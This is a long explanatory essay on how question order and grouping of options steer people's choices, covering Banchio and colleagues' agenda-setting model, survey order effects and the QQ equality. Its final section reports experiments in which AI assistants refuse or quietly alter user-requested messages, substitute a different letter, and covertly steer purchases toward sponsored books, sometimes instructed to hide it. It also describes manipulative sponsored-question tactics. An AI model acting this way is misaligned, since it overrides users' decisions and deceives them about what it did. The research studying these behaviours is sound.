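So far, the user has had to choose something from the list. Banchio and colleagues also consider a user who has an alternative elsewhere. The platform doesn't know the value of that alternative. If every group's average is below it, the user leaves and the platform earns nothing.

A user who wants only D, and finds it just good enough to stay for, will leave if the assistant asks "A or something else?", because that question groups D with two options the user finds worthless. To keep users like this, the assistant must sometimes list some of the options separately. With the same payoffs as before, it can list all four separately about 35% of the time and make a single offer otherwise. The guarantee falls from 0.44 to 0.35.

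When all four options appear separately, users simply pick their favourite. The mere possibility that some users will leave therefore gets our original user C in about a third of conversations, even before counting the times when the assistant offers C by itself. (Some less informative lists would give the platform the same guarantee, so it needn't be this generous.)

The platform gains far more if it can leave options out. If the user knows nothing about the missing options and has nowhere else to go, the platform does best by showing only A. It then earns 10 every time, and our user gets an option worth 5 to them, which they would not have chosen after any series of questions about the full list. Even a user who thought A was worthless would end up with it. Users always get something at least as good as the list's average when every option stays on it, but they lose this guarantee once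 the platform can remove options.

A platform gains nothing by hiding options if users can see the average value of the hidden options and leave when that average is higher than the value of any option shown. If a hidden group is good enough to make a user leave, the platform would do at least as well by offering that group.

Real users are somewhere in between. They can't see the average quality of the restaurants an assistant didn't mention, but someone who lives nearby may notice that a good one is missing. Banchio and colleagues also find that a platform should never hide anything if users have an alternative of unknown value, but this again assumes that policies are judged by their worst case. A company interested in average profit might accept losing the few customers who want only D.

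### Do people choose this way?

Banchio and colleagues describe their paper as a theoretical exercise, and it includes no data on how people respond to such questions. Two of its assumptions about users are particularly important.

One is that users are myopic. A user who looked ahead might well refuse B. Anyone who answers "something else" and then keeps choosing the group with the highest average can't end up with less than the average of the options left after refusing, as long as the assistant doesn't drop any of them along the way. So when our user compares 6 with 5.33, they are comparing the value of accepting B with the least they could get by refusing it. Here refusing always leads to C, because C is the only remaining option above the average of the three. The platform's influence over users who strongly favour D also comes entirely from their myopia, since they could get D by refusing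 the first offer.

The other assumption is that users judge a group by its average. People asked about fish may instead think of the best fish restaurant they can imagine. Someone who judged every group by its best member would always pick the group containing C, and so would end up with C whatever the assistant asked.

People also seem to value having a choice. In *Modeling Choice Among Assortments*, Kahn and Lehmann proposed that people choosing between groups of options care about a group's flexibility as well as its items, because they are unsure what they will want later. Their two laboratory experiments supported this. *Decision Focus and Consumer Choice among Assortments* (2006) cites earlier research in which people preferred the larger group. In our example, "something else" is a group of three. If its size made it seem even 0.7 points more attractive, the user would refuse B. The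 bias against lone alternatives that Kahn, Moore and Glazer allowed for would have the same effect.

Other evidence suggests that people are more likely to choose an option when it is singled out. Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein, in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, showed 299 people menus of six items in two categories, such as three animal charities and three environmental ones. Each menu listed the items in one category on separate lines and put the other three together on one line. When the animal charities had separate lines, 85% of participants chose one of them, compared with 53% when they shared a line. Across four kinds of menu, the average difference was 36 percentage points. Some participants received what they had chosen, so they had a reason to answer seriously.

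This is good evidence that grouping matters, but the participants could read the name of every item, so they weren't guessing at a group's average. In later experiments, Tannenbaum and colleagues found support for a different explanation, that people take the layout as a sign of what others usually choose. If people do the same in conversation, a user who hears "B or something else?" may conclude that B is the popular choice. The theory leaves out this influence, which could outweigh the pull of the larger group. We would need experiments with conversations, where the alternatives are out of sight, to learn which is stronger.

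The model may also understate what an assistant can do, because it assumes the platform knows nothing about the user. An assistant that already knew the user could go straight to the most profitable option they would accept, as with the insurance buyers.

### When the assistant's aims match the user's

An assistant that knows the user's favourite option, and wants the user to have it, needs to ask only one question. A user's favourite is at least as good as the average of the other options, so the user accepts it if the assistant offers it first. The user in our example would compare C, worth 10, with an average of 4 for the rest.

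A well-meaning assistant that doesn't know the user's tastes can still ask a bad question. Suppose it groups the restaurants by neighbourhood, with A and B in one and C and D in the other. Both groups average 5.5, so the user might choose the first neighbourhood and lose C because it is near a bad restaurant. If B and C were in one group and A and D in the other, the averages would be 8 and 3, and the user would choose the first group and then C. A useful question separates the options a person would like from those they wouldn't. For someone on a tight budget, that is probably a question about price.

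Hauser advises shoppers to compare similar products first and then compare the winners, starting with the easy comparisons. Suppose a shopper who cares mostly about colour is choosing among four televisions, one colour and one black-and-white in each of two sizes. The shopper would compare the two sets of each size and then choose between the winners. In Hauser's model, this makes the better products more likely to win than considering all four at once.

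An experiment supports comparing winners, though it grouped the options at random. Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2012), in *Designing a Sequential Choice Architecture to Reduce Choice Overload*, asked 111 people to choose among 16 lotteries, each with a different chance of paying $25. The objectively best lottery had about an 80% chance. Each participant chose in three ways, with slightly different lotteries each time.

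| Method | Participants who chose the best lottery |
|---|---|
| All 16 at once | 23% |
| Four at a time, with each winner going into the next round | 25% |
| Four at a time, with the four winners meeting in a final round | 36% |

Both step-by-step methods involved five rounds of four lotteries, but only the one with a final round clearly helped. In the other, the previous winner stayed on the screen, and people tended to stick with it. An assistant that asks "Do you want to keep this one, or would you prefer one of these?" is using this less helpful method. Participants ranked the more helpful method last when asked which they would like to use again, so an assistant that let users choose the method, or learned from their ratings, might move away from the one that works best.

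The platform's aims can also differ from the user's without being selfish. Banchio and colleagues suggest that its payoffs could represent safety, fairness or exposure to a balanced range of sources. An assistant could use the same technique to move someone from a favourite rumour site to a reliable newspaper. Whether the user should welcome this depends on who decides what is reliable, which is outside the scope of the mathematics.

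### Sponsored questions

Banchio's essay gives advertising as an obvious reason for the two sets of aims to diverge. Banchio asks whether a company that earns money from advertisers has an interest in showing the best restaurant or the one that paid the most. Banchio and colleagues note that much of the research on steering conversations also takes advertising as its main motive. An advertiser could, for example, pay for a *sponsored question*, which is a question or suggested follow-up included on the advertiser's behalf. Unlike a banner next to an answer, which leaves the user's list of options unchanged, a sponsored question can remove most of the list as soon as the user answers it.

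The four-option example shows what such a question might be worth. Suppose the assistant would normally recommend C, but the company that runs it sells the first question to the highest bidder, and the bidders know what this user likes. The owner of A should bid nothing, because the user will refuse A anyway. The owner of B would gain a customer by buying "Would you like B, or something else?" The question needn't include praise for B or a false claim about C.

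The owner of C also has a reason to bid, and could buy a question about D. Once the user has turned down D, they can no longer end up with B, and every possible series of questions leads to C. If the question about D were labeled "sponsored", the user would naturally assume that the owner of D had paid for it.

How the advertisers pay also matters. If they pay only when a user says yes, the company earns nothing by asking about D, which this user will refuse, so it has an incentive to ask about B. If they pay each time a question appears, the company can earn money from questions that nobody says yes to. Banchio also mentions platforms that benefit from keeping users talking. Such a platform could offer this user D, then B, then A, which takes three questions instead of one and happens to end with the user's favourite.

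## How question order shifts individual judgment

In Banchio and colleagues' model, the user's values stay fixed, and the questions affect only which option those values lead to. Real people's opinions are less stable, and answering one question can change how they answer the next. An *order effect* is a measured change in people's answers caused by the order of questions or information. Survey researchers usually test for one by randomly splitting a sample in half and giving the two halves the same questions in opposite orders.

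### Survey questions that affect each other

In 1948, 37% of Americans said the United States should let Communist reporters in to report for their home countries. The figure was 73% among people who had first been asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. The usual explanation is a *norm of evenhandedness*, by which people who have just claimed a right for their own side feel they should grant it to the other.

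The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser studied many question order effects in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (2018), Stark, Silber and colleagues repeated two of the classic experiments with 25,640 people in 12 countries.

In 1979, Schuman and Presser asked about 300 Americans whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. When this question came first, 60.7% said yes. When it followed a question about abortion in cases where there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby, 48.1% said yes. The order made almost no difference to answers to the question about birth defects.

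Stark and colleagues found a statistically significant drop in 12 of their 14 samples. These drops ranged from 3 points in Sweden to 21 in Germany, where support in one sample fell from 78% to 57%. Question order had no detectable effect in Japan.

The effect is therefore well established, but its cause is not. People who have just answered a question about abortion in the case of a birth defect may assume that the next question concerns only other reasons. Or wanting no more children may seem a weaker reason next to a birth defect. Either way, the effect should appear only where people consider a birth defect the better reason, but it also appeared in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where people approved of abortion equally often in both cases.

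The evenhandedness explanation fit the results better in the other experiment, which asked whether labour unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money on election campaigns. In 1947, 23% of Americans said yes for unions when that question came first and 16% when it came second. For businesses, the share was 13% when the question came first and 24% when it came second. If people are trying to be fair, the order should matter only where they favour one group over the other. Stark and colleagues found no effect in the four samples that had no clear favourite. In six of the seven that did, support for the less popular group was 4 to 6 points higher when its question came second.

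### Consistency and contrast

In 2002, David Moore of the polling company Gallup reviewed four pairs of questions that illustrate different kinds of order effect. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) gives the full results for people who expressed an opinion on both questions in a pair.

| | Agreed when it came first | Agreed when it came second |
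|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton is honest | 53% | 59% |
| Al Gore is honest | 76% | 67% |
| Newt Gingrich is honest | 48% | 41% |
| Bob Dole is honest | 69% | 71% |
| Many or almost all white people dislike black people | 42% | 54% |
| Many or almost all black people dislike white people | 46% | 56% |
| Pete Rose should be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame | 66% | 54% |
| Joe Jackson should be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame | 48% | 36% |

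(The figures that people usually quote for Clinton and Gore include respondents with no opinion. They are 50% and 57% for Clinton, and 68% and 60% for Gore.)

The ratings of Clinton and Gore show a *consistency effect*. They were 23 points apart when each man came first and 8 points apart when each came second. The ratings of Gingrich and Dole show a *contrast effect*, with the gap growing from 21 points to about 30. Both ratings rose in the pair about racial hostility, and both fell in the pair about baseball.

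These labels describe the results after the fact. Moore attributed the consistency effect to people seeing Clinton and Gore as similar. But Gingrich and Dole also led the same party, and it would have been hard to predict that comparing them would push their ratings apart. To choose the order that made Dole look better, an assistant would have had to test both.

### The QQ equality

There is a surprising regularity behind these different patterns. Wang and Busemeyer predicted that the share of people who give different answers to the two questions, yes to one and no to the other, is the same in both orders. They call this the *QQ equality*, short for "quantum question". For questions A and B, it is:

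*P*(A yes, B no) + *P*(A no, B yes) when A comes first = *P*(A yes, B no) + *P*(A no, B yes) when B comes first

The Clinton and Gore poll fits almost exactly.

| Who is honest? | Clinton question first | Gore question first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Only Clinton | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Only Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| Neither | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| **Different answers for the two men** | **22.1%** | **22.5%** |

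(The last row comes from unrounded figures.) Asking about Gore first moved about 7% of people from "neither" to "both", but hardly changed how many gave different answers about the two men. If the equality holds, any rise in the share who say yes twice must be matched by an equal fall in the share who say no twice.

The prediction comes from the mathematics of quantum theory, though Busemeyer and Wang (2015), in *Quantum Cognition*, stress that they are not suggesting the brain is a quantum computer. In the simplest version, "yes" and "no" to Clinton are two directions at right angles, and "yes" and "no" to Gore are the same pair rotated by an angle θ. A person's belief is an arrow in the same plane, and giving an answer turns the arrow to that answer's direction. The chance that the next answer differs is then sin²θ, whatever the first answer was and whichever question came first.

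In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues tested the equality on 70 national surveys, each with between 651 and 3,006 respondents, and on two laboratory experiments. For each survey, they compared the effect of order on the share of people answering "yes, no" with its effect on the share answering "no, yes". The equality requires these two effects to cancel out, so without sampling error their correlation would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.82, which is impressive for a prediction that the researchers could not adjust to fit the data.

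The equality failed for the baseball players. When the question about Rose came first, 34% of people gave different answers for the two men, compared with 19% when the question about Jackson came first. Wang and Busemeyer blame the background information that Gallup read out before each question, since the equality assumes that only the previous answer affects the next one. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) disputes this. If each question includes its background information, there are still just two questions in two orders, and the equality should hold.

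The equality is also doubtful evidence for quantum models in particular. The simplest quantum model implies that people who say yes to Clinton are as likely to then say yes to Gore as people who say yes to Gore are to then say yes to Clinton. In the Gallup poll, the figures were 92% and 74%. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, found that models this simple failed related tests on most of the existing data, so only more complicated quantum models could be right.

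A much more ordinary process would also satisfy the equality. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, considers people who repeat their first answer with probability *r* and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come alone. If *a* and *b* are the chances of a yes to each question when it comes first, the chance of two different answers is (1 − *r*) × [*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)]. Swapping *a* and *b* doesn't change this chance, so it is the same in either order.

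Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because it always pulls the second rating towards the first, and the ratings of Gingrich and Dole moved apart. Repetition also implies that order effects should be larger when the two initial ratings are further apart, but Kang notes that the correlation between this gap and the size of the effect was only 0.04 in the surveys. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* defends a broader class of repeat-choice models. In *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, Costello and Watts derive the equality from ordinary probability with random noise and priming, in which one question brings certain memories to mind for the next.

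The equality is of limited use to an agenda setter because it doesn't predict which question order would raise Clinton's rating, or by how much.

### The order in which people ask themselves questions

People also ask themselves questions when they work out what something is worth to them. According to *query theory*, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007, they ask these questions one at a time, and the first produces the most reasons because recalling those reasons makes it harder to think of others.

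Johnson and colleagues used this to explain the *endowment effect*, in which people who own a mug typically demand at least twice what other people think it is worth. On this account, owners first think of reasons to keep the mug, while people choosing between a mug and cash first think of reasons to take the money. When the researchers had people list their reasons in the opposite order, the endowment effect disappeared. Changing the order alone also produced a similar gap among people who didn't own a mug.

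Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, applied the theory to impatience. Suppose two people can each have either a $50 voucher today or a $75 voucher in three months. One will get the $50 voucher unless they choose to wait, and the other will get the $75 voucher unless they choose the earlier one. People tend to be more impatient when the earlier voucher is the default.

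In the first experiment, participants wrote down their thoughts as they decided. Those who had more impatient thoughts, and had them earlier, chose more impatiently, and this accounted for the difference between the two groups. But participants might have decided first and then thought of reasons to match, so the second experiment told people which reasons to list first. The difference reappeared when they listed reasons in the order people had used spontaneously, and vanished when they used the reverse order. In a third experiment, a memory task supported the idea that earlier thoughts had interfered with later ones.

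*Asymmetric discounting of gains and losses* extended this to payments. The usual pattern again disappeared when people began with thoughts favouring the alternative instead of the default.

These experiments are good evidence that the order of reasons can change choices, because the researchers assigned the order at random. The claim that reversing the order "eliminates" an effect is weaker, since a small remaining difference is easy to miss in a laboratory sample. Much of the evidence also comes from one group of collaborators, and Johnson or Elke Weber worked on all three papers.

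The order of people's thoughts can also depend on who they are. In 2010, Hardisty, Johnson and Weber asked 898 Americans to choose between products, one of which included a charge for its carbon emissions. Calling the charge a "tax" instead of an "offset" put off Republicans and independents but not Democrats. The researchers argued that the word "tax" led Republicans to think of objections first.

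An assistant can set this order openly. If someone is deciding whether to change energy supplier, it can begin with "What do you like about your current one?" or "What would you do with the money you'd save?" A good adviser would ask both questions, but if query theory is right, the user will think of fewer answers to whichever comes second.

### Cases that change principles

In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether question order also shifts people's general principles, which one might hope are more stable than the price of a mug. Their participants were professional philosophers, other academics and members of the public.

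Some of their scenarios were versions of the trolley problem. In one kind, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a person into its path. Most people object more to pushing. One justification is the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect.

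People who considered pushing first tended to judge diverting the trolley more harshly, and so were more likely to treat the two cases alike. Considering diversion first had much less effect on judgments of pushing. The philosophers were about as susceptible to this as everyone else. The researchers then asked about the general principles behind the scenarios, and the order of the cases substantially affected which principles the philosophers endorsed.

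A philosopher who has just condemned both actions has little reason to endorse a doctrine that distinguishes between them. In List's model, too, people keep their earlier judgments and adjust later ones to fit. *How Evaluations Bias Subsequent Judgments* cites an experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon in which people considering a complicated legal case similarly shifted their assessment of the arguments to fit the verdict they reached.

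In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order effects didn't shrink when they made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the scenario. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they had a stable opinion on the issue beforehand, or who specialised in it.

That is strong evidence that expertise doesn't protect against order effects, at least in cases like these. It is weaker evidence that order changes philosophers' long-term beliefs, because they judged the principles shortly after the cases. Someone who rejected the doctrine of double effect in a ten-minute survey may have accepted it again the next day.

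### Evidence that arrives in sequence

An assistant that recommends a hotel has to choose whether to mention the good location or the noisy street first. Sometimes the first item has more influence (*primacy*) and sometimes the last (*recency*). Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's *belief-adjustment model*, published in 1992, predicts when each will happen.

Let *S* be the strength of a belief, from 0 to 1. If someone updates after every piece of evidence, favourable evidence of strength *p* raises the belief by *βp*(1 − *S*), and unfavourable evidence of strength *n* lowers it by *αnS*, where *β* and *α* measure the person's sensitivity to favourable and unfavourable evidence. Unfavourable evidence therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and favourable evidence raises a weak belief more than a strong one.

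Suppose a user starts at 0.5, both sensitivities are 1, and the location and the noise each have a strength of 0.5.

| | Start | After one fact | After both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good location, then noisy street | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Noisy street, then good location | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The same two facts leave one user against the hotel and the other in favour of it. In general, putting the good news last leaves the belief higher by *αβpn*, which is 0.25 here. The formula doesn't include the starting belief, so the model predicts the same gap for an enthusiast and a sceptic. But a person who gives no weight to one kind of evidence (*α* or *β* is zero) shows no order effect.

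The prediction changes if people give an opinion only at the end. With a few simple facts, they then tend to form an impression from the first one and adjust it too little for the rest, so early facts have more influence (primacy). If the facts are complicated, people have to deal with them one by one anyway, so later facts again have more influence (recency). In a long series, people's attention flags, which leads to primacy.

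The belief-adjustment model predicts that when evidence is short and mixed, the latest item has more influence, and a recent experiment found this effect. James Yearsley and Jennifer Trueblood asked people how likely various candidates were to win their party's nomination in the 2016 US presidential election, given that each candidate had won one primary and lost another. The Psychonomic Society's *Disentangling our inner Schrödinger* reports that people always thought a candidate's chances were better when they learned of the win after the loss. The model's arithmetic is less well supported. Busemeyer and Wang cite large experiments on the order of evidence in which a quantum model predicted people's judgments more accurately than a traditional model of this type.

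Whoever runs a conversation can choose when to ask for a judgment. An assistant that asks "How does that sound?" after each fact makes the user update their judgment step by step, which favours whatever it mentions last. If it presents three short facts and then asks for a decision, the first is likely to count most.

Hearing a question rather than reading it may also matter. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, examined 548 Gallup experiments that varied the order of the two possible answers to a question. People on the telephone mostly favoured the answer they heard last, especially when the question was hard to understand. These experiments tested answer order rather than question order, but a voice assistant that reads out two options presents a similar choice.

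### How large the effects are, and when they disappear

In the survey experiments that Stark and colleagues repeated, the statistically significant shifts were mostly between 4 and 20 percentage points. The 36-point shift in 1948 is exceptional. Researchers chose to repeat these questions because their order had mattered before, so the typical effect for two questions picked at random must be much smaller. Wang and Busemeyer's model predicts an order effect only if answering one question changes how a person views the other, which is unlikely for unrelated questions such as someone's favourite colour and their opinion of Al Gore.

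An order effect can persist even when other questions separate the two that produce it. In 1983, Schuman and two colleagues put 17 unrelated questions between the ones about American and Communist reporters and still found the effect. Costello and Watts observe that the QQ equality doesn't seem to hold for questions that aren't consecutive, but that doesn't mean the order effect has gone.

Education does little to reduce question order effects. Stark and colleagues ran 100 tests of whether education changed the size of the effects, and only five were significant, about as many as chance would produce. When they combined all the abortion samples, the effect seemed slightly weaker among more educated people. Jon Krosnick and Schuman reported in 1988 that people who called their attitudes strong, important or certain were generally just as susceptible as other people to changes in how a survey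 asked its questions.

Schaeffer and Presser (2003), in *The Science of Asking Questions*, point to studies suggesting that question order matters less when people read a questionnaire themselves than when an interviewer reads it to them. This is probably because readers can look ahead or go back. In a text chat, they can only go back, because the next question doesn't exist yet.

Order effects can be temporary. In *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, Busemeyer and Wang (2017) asked 325 people about an issue, then a related one, and then the original issue again, using 12 sets of issues. Their model predicts that the middle question will make the original answer uncertain again, and they concluded that the results supported this. An assistant that treats a user's early answer as settled may therefore be relying on an answer the user would no longer give.

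All these results are averages over groups, so they can understate how far someone could shift judgments by choosing the order for each person. Suppose that asking about Gore first would turn 15% of people in favour of Clinton and 8% against him. A poll would show a net gain of 7 points. But an assistant that knew how each person would react could ask only the 15% about Gore first and gain the full 15 points.

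These people are hard to identify. A user can hear a question for the first time only once, so even a company with complete records never sees how that user would have answered in the other order. It would have to randomise the order across many users and predict each person's reaction from those of similar people. The carbon charge experiment suggests that this could work, because party affiliation was enough to predict who would react to a single word.

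## Experiments on AI assistants that steer choices

No published experiment seems to have an AI assistant ask everyone the same questions and vary only their order. Most experiments on AI steering change what the assistant says, recommends or leaves out, so they can't isolate the effect of order. A few come closer by rearranging the information people see.

### The same information in a different order

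Amazon's product pages show an AI summary of customer reviews before the reviews themselves. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether this placement matters. They showed 278 US residents four products, including a camera and a dog leash, and asked how they felt about each one and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. Participants answered on five-point scales three times: after the product description, then after the AI summary and after four customer reviews, in random order. The researchers wrote positive and negative versions of each summary by swapping praise for criticism, so the summary sometimes contradicted the reviews.

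The summary moved people's feelings about a product by about 0.9 points in its own direction when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had much the same influence in either position.

Both groups read the same kinds of text, so order caused the difference. But the analysis measured how far each text moved people, not where the two groups ended up. A summary that comes first may have more influence at the time, then lose it when the shopper reads the reviews. Asking for a rating after every text may also have made people update step by step, which Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts will favour later information. Someone who reads everything before making a single decision might behave differently.

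Participants didn't always recognise what had moved them. The AI summary had more influence than the reviews in 27% to 28% of cases, but people ranked it as more helpful in only 15.6%. (A text can be influential without being helpful, so these aren't necessarily mistakes.)

Order also affects the assistants themselves. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), ten AI models answered questions using a search tool. The first page of results always contained the same documents, and the researchers varied only whether the first document supported the right answer or a wrong one. This changed the answers of nine models, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, the order had a detectable effect on only one model.

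This is partly because models don't always open the second document. In the 58 trials where the wrong document came first and Claude Opus 5 also opened the right one, it never gave the wrong answer. When it didn't open the right one, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. Another model opened the right document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them. Whoever orders the search results can therefore influence an assistant's recommendation before the user answers any questions.

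*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared versions of an assistant that asked questions at different points in the conversation. One version suggested possible causes of the user's symptoms and then asked for more details. Another asked questions for at least four turns before suggesting anything. The team used the first approach in all its later versions. The comparison was qualitative, so it doesn't show how often the timing changed what people decided to do.

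### Which questions the assistant asks

*Is That Clear?* tests what happens when an assistant asks about some parts of a decision and not others. Each of its 180 participants completed three everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock, and had a list of requirements for each task. Half answered two clarifying questions before the assistant made recommendations, and half got recommendations straight away. In two tasks, the assistant broke one of the requirements, for example by proposing a two-week wait for a lock that had to be installed within a week.

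People who had answered questions averaged 55 seconds reading the response, compared with 81 seconds for those who hadn't. They also accepted more responses unchanged (60% against 46%). This was partly reasonable, because their answers had made the recommendations fit their tastes better. But they also accepted 52% of the faulty responses, compared with 39% for the other group.

Within the group that answered questions, the assistant's choice of topics affected which mistakes participants noticed. Each mistake appeared equally often in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about and in a part that it hadn't. When the mistake was in a part they had answered a question about, participants accepted 60% of the faulty responses and described the mistake in 23% of cases. When it was elsewhere, they accepted 43% and described the mistake in 37% of cases.

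When the assistant asked about installation, people seem to have assumed that it had dealt with the installation date, instead of checking the date themselves. The researchers randomised the order of the two questions, so order doesn't explain this. The questions may not be the only cause, though. People may also have looked harder at the part they weren't asked about because a random draw had settled it and they didn't like the result. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need an assistant that asks a question and then ignores the answer.

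An assistant can also set the agenda by speaking first. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), an assistant for browsing content either opened the conversation or waited for the user to do so. When it spoke first, users took an average of 89 seconds to come across the kinds of content that their feed had underrepresented, compared with 247 seconds when it waited. The variety of what they viewed also increased more. This is partly because they started talking to the assistant sooner, since only half of the other group opened the chat in the first five minutes.

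The two groups felt about equally in control, with average ratings of 5.14 and 4.89 out of 7. The researchers call this an important null result, but people can feel in control while being steered, and with only 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Pressing people to decide may increase their doubt. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) studied an AI agent that helped people reflect on their plans. Participants whom the agent more often asked to decide reported more doubt about their plans at the end, even after the researchers controlled for initial doubt, age and gender. But the agent asked again whenever someone failed to choose, so the participants' own indecision could explain both the repeated requests and the doubt.

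### Earlier conversations and later requests

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can apply something like List's priority-to-the-past rule to a user who has changed their mind.

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six AI models each talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. The executive insisted in some conversations that the removal was right, wavered in others, and came to regret it in others. The executive then asked for a message that went against the conversation. If they had insisted or wavered, the message was to offer Alex the job back. If they had come to regret the removal, it was to announce a search for someone else.

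Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the message in 4 of 45 conversations, while GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 messages, so the earlier conversation caused the refusals. Claude usually resisted no matter which way the executive had changed their mind. Two other models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5, mostly resisted rehiring Alex, which suggests that their views about the decision mattered too.

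A model that writes the requested message can still change what the message does. Of the 197 messages the models wrote, 36% contained unrequested changes, such as an added apology. In a second scenario, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses did this properly. Another 36 told the board that the stock market listing was paused or delayed.

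These results show that an assistant's behaviour can depend on what happened earlier in a conversation, but the conversations differed in content as well as order, because an executive who regrets a decision gives different reasons from one who defends it. A test of order alone would need the executive to make the same statements in a different sequence.

Yang then tested how people react when an assistant resists. The 360 participants imagined they had $10,000 invested in a startup and worked with a scripted assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. After the lead investor pulled out, they all chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Only the assistant's reply to this request varied.

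| Assistant's reply | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a letter suspending the investment | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the participant's own earlier reason | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| Questioned the decision without citing anything specific | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view | 61% | 0% | 39% |
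| Openly objected, citing the earlier conversation | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Wrote a suspension letter without mentioning the change | 12% | 75% | 13% |

The fall from 88% to 55% may combine an agenda effect with the effect of extra effort. The assistant reopened a settled question without appealing to anything the participant had said before, but those participants also had to repeat their request to get a letter, and some may not have bothered. Citing the earlier conversation made no detectable difference.

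The substituted letter worked by changing the option people were shown. They could ask for a correction, but most sent the letter they were given, and they rated this assistant as no more intent on persuading them than the one that complied. Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 11 later said they wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they wanted to suspend, but that doesn't mean the letter persuaded them all, because 43% of the people who got the correct letter also ended up favouring suspension. No real money was at stake, and many participants were probably not very attached to the decision.

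### Assistants that sell books

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) describes a January 2024 experiment in which 528 people in the UK chose between two novels by Haruki Murakami after talking to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4. The researchers secretly told the assistant which book to favour. They estimated that 36% of participants would have changed their choice if it had favoured the other one.

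The study had no neutral assistant, so this figure compares people steered one way with people steered the other. If steering worked equally well in both directions, each would have moved about 18% of people away from what they would have chosen with a neutral assistant. The purchase was also hypothetical. About 39% of participants failed to notice the steering, but the assistant also influenced those who did notice.

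In one of the published conversations, the assistant used a question to help steer the user towards *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic novel it was supposed to favour. The user liked fantasy and crime, which suited *Kafka on the Shore*, a novel with talking cats. The assistant asked whether the user agreed that it was exciting to venture outside one's usual genres. The user agreed, and the assistant then recommended *Norwegian Wood* as a good match for an adventurous reader. This resembles the tactics Riker described, because the assistant introduced a criterion that favoured *Norwegian Wood* without trying to change the user's taste for fantasy. However, it also suggested that *Kafka on the Shore* might be frustrating, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the question from that of the sales talk.

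Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, come closer to separating them. They had 2,012 US readers of eBooks choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or an assistant based on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books that participants saw were "sponsored". To measure detection, the researchers asked participants which books they thought the system had promoted and calculated the share that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion was scored as zero.

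| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

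The second row is probably the best available estimate of the effect of order alone in a conversation with an AI assistant. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, about 20% of people would have picked one if position made no difference. Putting those books first therefore added about 7 percentage points. The result is significantly above chance, but not significantly higher than the figure for the search engine. Telling the assistant to persuade people added another 34 points.

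The persuasive assistants wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. They also added caveats to the other books or described them perfunctorily, and these two tactics predicted success better than any form of praise for the sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues compare this to "selective neglect". It resembles leaving an option off the agenda, except that the option stays on the screen. Because the models chose when to use each tactic, we can't be sure that the tactics caused people's choices.

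The warning and labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that labels are useless, because with groups of this size the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. Even after a 12-point fall, far more people would choose a sponsored book with the persuasive assistant than with the one that only changed the order.

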